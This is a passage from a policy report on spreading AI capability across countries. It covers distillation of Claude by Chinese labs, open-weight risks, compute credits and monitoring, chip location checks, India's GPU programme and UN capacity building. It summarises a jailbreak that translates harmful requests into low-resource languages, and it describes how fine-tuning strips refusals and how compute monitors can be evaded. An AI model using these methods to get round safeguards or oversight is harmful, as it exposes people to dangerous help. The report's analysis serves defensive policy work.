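Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. It adds that the American companies face similar accusations over the data used to train their own models.

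The reported numbers grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. China has rejected the American claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants to protect the American lead, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

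It is also uncertain how much capability the Chinese labs gained from the exchanges. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. American security agencies are more confident. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies.

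The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period it gives.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, is the most detailed critic of the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges from February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's training included a dataset of about 20 billion tokens of this kind, so he accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible, which was reasonable for 150,000 exchanges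 but is harder to defend for 12 million.

Lambert's main argument is that distillation contributes a smaller share of the final result as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts many problems and learns from its own successes and failures. A teacher model's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts. He adds, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have helped Moonshot's Kimi K3, whereas the American agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 for K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise says that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is not the main driver of Chinese progress.

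The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both think that a teacher model's answers can quickly improve a student model in a subject where it is weak. They disagree about how much of the remaining gap the student's developer can close without its own chips and engineers, and the public evidence cannot settle that question. SCSP points out that Chinese models could have narrowed the gap through good engineering as well as through copying.

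Cost is not much of a barrier to the quick start. Lambert says that a dataset for this kind of training has typically held about a million prompts. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per answer, his range for the Claude exchanges, and $15 per million output tokens, the whole set would cost $150,000 to $375,000. Collecting good prompts and obtaining the reasoning would cost extra. By comparison, the compute alone to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million.

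### Whether the dangerous part passes too

Providers worry that a student will acquire the teacher's abilities without its restrictions. The student learns the teacher's refusals only if its developer includes them in the training. Anthropic says that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either. The company has not published the experiment in enough detail for others to check it. The result is plausible, however, because general reasoning is useful for almost everything, which is also why coding skills are hard to filter.

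If Anthropic is right, blocking dangerous questions is not enough to stop a model's dangerous abilities from spreading to other models. Fable 5 refuses to write exploits, but it is the same model as Mythos 5, and training another model on millions of its harmless programming answers, a process called distillation, might pass on some of the abilities its safeguards block. A provider can avoid this only by limiting who may use its strongest models. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models.

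For public models, developers have concentrated on hiding the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time, but from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer defences, only 0.2% of the time. Anthropic said in October that distillers were obtaining 90 to 99% less reasoning because of its own measures, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Distillers can still copy the ordinary answers, because customers pay to see them. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies also buy logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts, which checks on suspicious accounts would not catch.

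### Why nobody can recall open weights

An API provider that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can block it for every user within a day. A developer that has published its weights can only release a safer version and ask people to switch. The old weights keep working without the developer, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer may sue a company that breaks the licence, but it does not know who most of its users are.

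In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta had some copies taken down, but others remained in circulation. Gomes notes that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that users increasingly post altered versions of other people's work. Free programs such as Ollama run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor them. The largest models still need expensive hardware, but anyone can rent it.

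### The case for releasing them anyway

The main attraction of an open model for recipients is that nobody can take it back. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost access for more than two weeks. A hospital running an open model on its own server would not have been affected. It could also adapt the model to a local language without asking permission, keep patient records on site and avoid per-token charges, although it would have to pay for the machine and for someone to maintain it.

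Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues on security grounds that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. He expects people who cannot get a model openly to use informal channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, and he argues that regulators would see less in each case. Few countries could respond by training their own models, since only 39 host a public cloud region and only 30 of those offer graphics chips.

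His evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither hardware smuggling nor office workers breaking company rules shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing their most capable weights. Some users would certainly turn to other open models, but that would do little harm if those models were less dangerous than the ones withheld.

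Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because fine-tuning can remove refusals from closed models too. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment supports his claim about fine-tuning. But OpenAI could respond by screening training examples and closing accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. Gomes acknowledges that the openness that helps poorer countries also lets users remove safeguards, and he calls the two effects inseparable.

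Gomes would therefore put the controls into chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, and the most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents copying. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. By preventing copying, he concedes a good deal to the other side, since a model that its recipient cannot copy is no longer open in the usual sense. For the most capable models, his proposal is closer to licensed national hosting than to open release.

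A stronger argument for openness is that publishing a model adds little danger, and gives users more choice, if people can already download an equally capable one. Publishing the first open model able to write reliable exploits, however, would add a great deal of danger. Because the added danger falls as other developers catch up, it is better to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to use the model to repair their software. A developer that publishes first cannot later restrict the model to hosted access. Waiting also does harm, mostly in places where hosted access works badly, such as a clinic with a computer but no dependable connection.

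## Sharing computing power through metered, revocable credits

A university that downloads a large open-weight model still needs expensive chips to run it, and usually more of them to adapt it. A government, charity or cloud company could give the university either chips or compute credits, which pay for time on chips in a data centre that somebody else runs. The giver can limit the credits, monitor how the university uses them, and withdraw them.

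### How a credit works

An applicant describes its project and asks for a number of accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip designed for AI work, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Running 100 of them for ten hours uses 1,000 accelerator-hours. The programme checks who the applicant is, whether it is eligible, and whether the request fits the project. If the programme approves the request, a cloud company opens an account with a fixed allowance and an end date.

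The company then deducts time as the user's jobs run. This requires no new technology, because cloud companies already meter their customers for billing, sometimes by the second (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). When the allowance runs out, the user has to apply for more. The giver can refuse, and can close the account early if the user lied about its identity or work.

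Dennis and colleagues point out that credits spare a recipient from buying costly hardware that it could not easily resell, and that the donor can raise or lower the allowance as needs change. Donated chips would keep working for years even if the donor objected to how they were used, and the donor would have to track remotely who had them.

Credits can pay for two different services. With infrastructure as a service, the user gets a bare virtual machine, a remote computer on which it can install any software and train any model. With platform as a service, the user builds applications with tools the provider has already set up. A platform could offer a list of approved open models and a tool for fine-tuning them, and keep the results on the provider's servers. This would be much easier to supervise than a bare machine, and it suits a hospital or a small company with few engineers. Dennis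 and colleagues think bare machines matter most to technically advanced users, who may want to design new kinds of model. A country that hopes to build its own AI research will therefore ask for bare machines, even though they are harder to control.

### What a month on 1,000 chips can do

Suppose a programme grants 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 accelerator-hours. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The grant then delivers

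1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table compares this with some jobs a user might want to do, using the rules of thumb for training and inference from the start of this report.

| Job | FLOP | Accelerator-hours | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | 290 | 17 minutes |
| Process a trillion tokens with the same model | 1.4 × 10²³ | 97,000 | 4 days |
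| Train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | about 10 months |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 69 million | about 8 years |

Running a model usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, so the second job would take longer in practice. A user would more likely do the fine-tuning on 32 chips for about nine hours.

A cap on accelerator-hours can therefore stop a recipient from training a frontier model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) suggests a way to set the cap. It assumes that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and calls a control "effectively safe" if it makes training take three years or more, by which time the leading models will have advanced. By that standard, the limit would be about 2,600 H100s per customer to prevent a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 260 to prevent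 one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip gives about 38,000 chips. Newer chips are faster, and a given chip runs faster with lower-precision arithmetic. A programme should therefore set its cap in operations, or adjust the hours it allows for each type of chip.

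The cap, like the American limit on remote access to chips, does almost nothing to stop a recipient from adapting or running an existing open model. The fine-tuning job in the table uses about 1/2,500 of the month's grant, and a cap low enough to prevent it would make the grant too small to be useful.

### What a provider can observe

If the giver cannot tell good uses from bad ones by the size of the grant, it has to look at the users and their work. Heim and colleagues want governments to treat cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they require banks to check customers and airlines to check passengers. They classify the information a provider could use according to how easily a customer could falsify it.

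A customer can fake identity details such as its name, address and internet location, but it can hardly fake the billing record of which chips it used and for how long. A provider can use that record alone to calculate the most computing that any job could have used, as in the example above, without knowing what the job was. Most providers also record power use and traffic between machines to keep their equipment working. They do not normally see the customer's code or data, because they design their systems to prevent this.

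Identity checks can go beyond the usual form and credit card. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests asking who ultimately owns a customer and comparing the customer's stated purpose with its line of business. For example, a small biology laboratory that asks for an unusual amount of computing power might warrant further checks. But the paper rates the comparison's effectiveness as low, since a front company can invent a business to match its request.

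A provider can also try to tell from the chips' behaviour whether a job is training a model, running one, or doing something else, such as forecasting the weather. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that had reached 95% accuracy on a research dataset, but warned that real customers use more varied hardware and software. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

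Later tests have been more accurate and have included users who try to hide what they are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. The method distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases. It also misclassified about 3% of the jobs that were not training, so a provider running 10,000 such jobs would have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

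These readings are useful only if the suspect cannot tamper with them. Someone who rents a machine on credits does not control its sensors, but someone who owns the chips might. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs provide few readings an outsider can trust when the owner does not cooperate.

Two studies therefore measured a chip's electricity supply from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified the type of work with 97% accuracy. They detected the hardest disguise to spot 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% with a further check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for any departure from the work the operator had declared. His monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training on the test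 day and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That result is impressive for one chip, but a cluster of 1,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Both studies used a single H200, and Kimpson's test model was tiny by current standards. He also found that an operator who corrupted the reference recordings could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

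A bigger problem for a credit programme is that training is usually allowed. A university could fine-tune a model on Hausa health leaflets or on virology papers, and the power readings may look the same for both training jobs. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot currently verify what data a customer uses without access to the customer's code and data. Classifying workloads would help most where a user had promised only to run models, or where a programme wanted to find its few very large training jobs.

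*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the distinction between training and running a model could stop being a reliable boundary as developers get more capability from computing used while a model runs.

### Splitting a job among providers

A user who wants to exceed a cap can open several accounts. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after structuring in banking, the practice of splitting a deposit so that each part stays below the amount a bank must report. The user could train a model partway on one account, then move it to the next, so that no single account runs the whole job. This hides the total computing power used but doesn't shorten the training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 1,000 chips at a time would still take eight years.

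Using many accounts at once is a greater threat to the cap. Ten grants of 1,000 chips each could in principle complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one month, where a single grant would take ten. The sites would have to exchange updates over the internet, which has usually been too slow for large models, but newer methods need far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 with such methods synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Some earlier experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used just four servers with eight chips each, so nobody knows how well the methods would work for frontier models.

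Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible if providers verify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using coded identifiers instead of names. They base this on the information providers can collect and did not test it on real traffic. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. That may be true of training at a single site, but a job split across several sites needs only medium-sized ones, which are much more common. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives a more doubtful assessment, predicting that detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

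Public credit programmes could do some of this more easily than commercial providers. They already know whom they have funded, and they could require applicants to disclose other grants and compare recipient lists with each other before approving a large grant.

### What supervision costs the user

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that data about a computing job, even without its contents, can reveal something about a customer's information. Patterns of use might show when a company is preparing a new product or a ministry is dealing with an emergency. Providers also keep records that a government can demand under its own laws, which matters more when the user is a public body in another country. Heim and colleagues also warn that closer oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments.

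A bare virtual machine gives a hospital more privacy than a hosted model does. The hospital can run an open model on it without sending patient records to the model's developer, and the cloud company does not normally inspect the work. A pre-configured service is easier for the provider to supervise, partly because the provider can see more of what the user is doing.

Confidential computing might reduce this conflict by using secure enclaves to let a customer prove something about a job, such as that it used an approved model, without showing the provider the rest. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary technology into accelerators and servers would take two to four years. The proof would cover only the properties someone had chosen to check, so proving that a job used an approved model would not reveal what prompts users gave it.

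### Checks built into the chips

Some proposals would let a supplier hand over the chips and keep part of the control that credits provide. The most developed is a check on location. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is

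d = 200,000 km/s × (round-trip time) / 2.

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software for this kind of location check would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

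The check does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is, and that someone might take over one of the trusted servers. They suggest running the check continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Inspectors can be fooled too. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking chips at random and asking their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country. A credit programme doesn't need such checks because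 the chips never leave the provider.

Knowing where hardware is does not show how it is being used. The training records and expiring licences that Gomes describes would go further, but they would give a supplier power over hardware that a customer had bought. T20 Brasil, a policy brief from the network of think tanks that advises the G20, recommends that governments rule out remote hardware controls unless they agree on them by consensus. Credits at least make the supplier's power clear from the start.

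### India's subsidised GPUs

Most public computing programmes, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the AI Research Resource in Britain, and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers, serve researchers and companies in rich countries. Dennis and colleagues worry that these programmes may widen the gap between countries. They also mention a 2024 American pledge of $100 million for skills and AI access in developing countries, which is only slightly more than the estimated cost of the computing that trained GPT-4.

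India is the main exception with published figures. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) for AI development as a whole, according to Digital India, a government site. Private cloud companies supply the GPUs, and the government pays part of the bill. Users pay 65 rupees (about 70 to 75 US cents) an hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. At that price, the fine-tuning job in the table would cost a little over $200 if the chips performed like H100s.

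Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply. In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the IndiaAI Mission had 38,231 GPUs and had approved 190 projects, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government entities had 78 of the projects, and start-ups and small businesses had 46.

Uptake has lagged behind supply. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, found that just over 300 users had 15,114 GPUs in use in February, out of about 40,000 on offer. The government still planned to add 25,000 more. Takshashila suspects that bureaucracy is keeping people out, and notes that start-ups need official recognition and proof of AI experience to qualify.

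Another possible reason is that the government's totals include chips that users cannot yet access. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports that cloud companies had installed about 17,300 GPUs by June 2025, around half of the 34,333 approved. Executives and researchers also told Business Standard in 2026 that cheap computing alone would probably not close India's AI gap.

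If users shared the occupied GPUs equally, each would have about 50. If these performed like H100s, one user would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But India deliberately gives some users more than others. It selected 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals, mainly to build Indian models. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*, India pays the whole computing bill for companies training large general models and 40% of the bill for other work.

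India thus gives its largest subsidy to the kind of work that a cautious foreign donor would cap. A government funding its own companies hopes they will catch up with the leaders. IndiaAI is therefore good evidence about how to allocate and price credits and how slowly people take them up, but not about whether recipients would accept a cap set by another country.

### Comparison with leased reactor fuel

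Like Russia's fuel supply to the Bushehr reactor, compute credits let the recipient use something it did not have to produce, and the supplier can stop providing it. But Russia takes back the spent fuel and the plutonium in it, whereas a cloud company cannot take back what a user has already computed and downloaded.

A user could download a fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights in about 20 minutes over a fast connection. The provider meters outgoing traffic and would notice the transfer, but it could not tell from the volume alone whether the files were a model or a collection of medical scans. The provider could keep the weights on its servers by offering only a pre-configured service. The recipient would then have no copy of its own and would lose access to the model when it lost the credits.

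Withdrawing credits works badly as a punishment for misuse. Someone who used credits to strip the safeguards from an open model could finish within a day and carry on elsewhere after losing the account. But a clinic that runs a diagnostic service on credits would lose the service the day they were withdrawn. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of durable access to computing. A credit programme could offer something similar by promising long notice before it cuts off a working public service, while keeping the right to stop a new training job at once.

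## Sharing skills, data and institutions

In February 2026, well over half of the subsidised chips in India's computing programme had no users. Cheap computing helps a hospital only if the hospital has staff who can use it, data about its own patients, and someone who can judge whether the results are good. Governments and the UN call help with these needs "capacity building". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations release that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

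### Four activities with one name

A 2025 United Nations report divides AI capacity into "foundations", such as compute, data, models and skills, and "enablers", such as national strategies and international cooperation. This puts literacy courses and chips in the same group, which may be sensible for planning a budget. The table instead sorts capacity building by how much dangerous capability it spreads.

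| Activity | Dangerous capability it spreads | What a recipient would still need to do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people to use and adapt AI | Little | A capable model without safeguards, hazardous data and, for biology, laboratory skill |
| Building local data and test sets | Very little, except for some biological data | Nearly everything |
| Equipping regulators and evaluators | Little from rules and procedures, more from some tests | A capable model to run or train freely |
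| Training researchers who could build frontier models | The most | Tens of thousands of chips, a very large dataset and unpublished methods |

A course on adapting models teaches fine-tuning, which people can misuse to remove a model's refusals. But free tutorials teach the same technique, so cancelling the course would mainly hurt the health ministry that wanted it. The Massachusetts laboratory trial also suggests that knowing how to use AI is far from enough to carry out a biological attack.

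Local data is even safer to share, since recordings of spoken Wolof or photographs of diseased cassava leaves don't teach a model to write software exploits. The exception is hazardous virus data, which a national laboratory might hold and should keep out of shared datasets. Local data can also be used against the people it came from, since software that transcribes a farmer's question in dialect can transcribe a tapped phone call.

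Regulators need to learn how to buy AI systems, test them and investigate their failures. Rich countries have not finished this work either. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

Training people to do frontier AI research is the closest AI equivalent to employing a foreign engineer in a centrifuge laboratory. People who have run very large training jobs know which data mixtures worked, how to rescue an unstable run, and which promising ideas failed. Developers publish little of this. A student would learn much less of it from a master's degree in machine learning than from two years at a leading company.

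Even so, a returning researcher could not build a frontier model without the chips. Refusing to train foreigners may also achieve little, at least against a country with strong universities. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half of those they could trace had studied and worked only in China.

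### What the UN's scientific panel found

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. South Centre (2026) records that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In November 2026 the panel published its second thematic brief, on capacity building, just before a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados.

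A country can gain AI capacity by using existing systems, running or adapting open-weight models, or building its own, according to a panel's brief described in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. It says the effect of frontier models on whole economies remains uncertain, whereas applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have documented benefits.

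If the panel is right, a supplier could help with most of what countries need without sharing a frontier model. But fine-tuning an open-weight model, even on harmless text, can weaken its safeguards. Any programme that teaches people to adapt a model should therefore teach them to check afterwards that it still refuses harmful requests.

The panel also concluded that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any investment, yet currently attract the least money. A hospital will probably replace its current model with a better one, but a carefully transcribed set of Hausa recordings can help adapt the new model too. The panel says countries can produce useful language models at modest cost from open models, rented compute and curated local data.

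Access alone leaves large gaps. Boechat, citing the brief, reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the global South, and that about two billion people were still offline. Those who do get online may find that AI models work badly in their language. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's work, mentions substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and recommends test sets developed with native speakers.

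Such a test set can be quite small. If a model answers 80% of 400 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.04,

or about four percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a gap of 15 or 20 points between English and Hausa, and a small team could write 400 questions. A health ministry would then know whether to put the model in its clinics.

The panel also found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages (those with little digital text). Yong, Menghini and Bach gave an early demonstration in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% of them in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Developers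 have improved their safeguards since then, but evidently not equally in every language.

This weakness affects more than the people who speak those languages, because an attacker in London can use a translation program to exploit a gap in a model's Zulu safeguards. A supplier that pays Zulu speakers to test the model's refusals gets a safer product, and the testers learn a useful skill without gaining any dangerous capability.

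Xinhua also reports the panel's view that countries can avoid many AI risks by choosing narrower systems or adapting open ones. That seems optimistic, given what the panel found about languages. Gill is more cautious in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, saying that AI risks do not arise only at the frontier and that countries' capacity to assess them remains "deeply uneven".

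### What the Shanghai organisation and the UN have to show

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest body in the field. China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. The next day, China pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years.

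China's target comes to 1,000 places a year, including seminars as well as longer training. Spread evenly over roughly 130 developing countries, that is fewer than eight each. Morocco alone aims to train and certify 200,000 people by 2030, according to Boechat. China's places could still matter a good deal to a small country if they went to the people who will run its AI regulator.

Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that WAICO can contribute to capacity building, AI adoption and technical standards for robots. He said that for it to succeed, donors should coordinate with one another, recipient governments should set the priorities, and the help should fit local languages and cultures. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, has been more reserved. Its head of AI, Jason Slater, said that the UN would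 be a partner to WAICO but added: "We will observe, we will wait and see."

The UN's own programme is older. Its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* proposed a capacity-building network and a global fund. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the network now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The fund is still a proposal. UNIDO has also published readiness indicators, developed with Tsinghua University in Beijing, that help governments assess their progress in adopting AI. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* describes another UN effort to close language gaps through "local language accelerators".

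The numbers of signatories, centres and training places measure how much a programme has set up. The IAEA has a better result to report from Niger, where people it trained now treat cancer patients. An equivalent result in AI would be a ministry that tested a diagnostic tool in its own languages and rejected it, or trainees who were still working in AI two years later. The Nigerian trial of after-school lessons with a chatbot came closer to this standard than any of the bodies' announcements, because it measured what the pupils learned.

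### Does capacity building deepen dependence?

McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's approach undermines itself. The panel's July report warned that a handful of firms in a few countries control compute, data and engineering talent, and that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards. Yet the UN wants to spread AI faster, partly through a fund that may depend on those same firms for money, compute, models and training materials.

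McNeil adds that investment at home does not necessarily solve the problem. A domestic company can build a local data centre and still depend on Nvidia chips, Amazon or Microsoft cloud services, and OpenAI models, so the country gains capacity but little control. Companies also have an interest in faster adoption. At the Bridgetown summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI needed to spread more quickly in the global South, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

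The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that many developing countries already have high public debt, and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. It argues that these countries can afford to improve governance and help businesses use existing AI. On this view, waiting for independence in AI would mean giving up benefits that are available now.

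Another reply is to base programmes on open-weight models. Hrant Kostanyan argues in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that such models let users own AI infrastructure instead of renting a service. He leads AI governance at Reflection, which develops open models, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He cites a figure that three providers account for about 88% of AI API use, but it covers American companies, and the share may be quite different in Kenya.

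I think McNeil's criticism is right about donated compute but much weaker for skills and data. A cloud company can stop donating credits, but it can't take back what an engineer has learned, and most of what she knows about preparing data or testing models would also apply to a competitor's product. A course that teaches only one company's tools is partly a marketing programme. Donors could reduce that problem by including at least one open model in every course and letting recipients keep ownership of local datasets. Neither step would give poor countries the control over chips or frontier models that McNeil ultimately wants for them. He doesn't say which reforms would achieve it, and he accepts that the UN cannot impose them.

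### Is safety knowledge the safest thing to share?

Much knowledge about AI safety can be shared without making anyone better at building AI. Examples include guides to reporting incidents, methods for protecting model weights from theft, and checklists for hospital procurement. Suppliers also benefit from sharing safety knowledge when it helps other countries recognise dangerous models. Evaluation know-how is harder to share safely because it may also help recipients build AI.

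An automated test of a model consists of tasks and a grader that decides whether each attempt succeeded. If rᵢ is 1 when the model succeeds at task i and 0 when it fails, its average score on n tasks is

J = (1/n) Σ rᵢ.

An evaluator uses a set of tasks and a grader to calculate a model's score, J. A developer using reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise J on the same kind of tasks. Developers can therefore also use a good automatic test of exploit writing to train a model to write exploits. A few dozen tasks would teach the model little, but software that generates thousands of new ones would be valuable for training.

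Evaluators also need to know how to get the best performance out of a model, because a careless test could miss a dangerous ability. They give the model tools, let it make several attempts, and improve its instructions. These techniques help ordinary users just as much. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated that most raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

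Research on making models behave well has had similar effects. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper used human ratings to train models to follow instructions, a method that safety researchers had helped develop. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-weight version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The method made models more helpful and easier to control, and also made them much better products.

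Hazardous datasets are the clearest case for caution. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on documents from safety research. This material had been gathered to help developers measure and remove dangerous knowledge, but it was equally useful for restoring it. Publishing a test can also make it unreliable, because later models may be trained on its questions and then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

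Governments can still share evaluation techniques with one another. Leading developers already have these techniques, and a regulator that learns them would have no frontier model to apply them to. The main risk is that the most sensitive test tasks reach a developer or attacker who has a capable model but lacks good material to train it on. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute publicly released Inspect, its general software for running tests, but it keeps details of its own test methods confidential.

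Other countries could use sensitive tests without holding copies. A regulator in Nairobi might choose the model and the languages, and a trusted institute could then run the tests on its own servers and send back the scores with a few harmless examples. The regulator would have to trust the institute's results, much as the user of a "black box" enrichment plant has to trust the supplier's design. But it could check some of the results itself, because tests of medical accuracy in Swahili are safe to share in full.

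## Why recipients ask for their own capability

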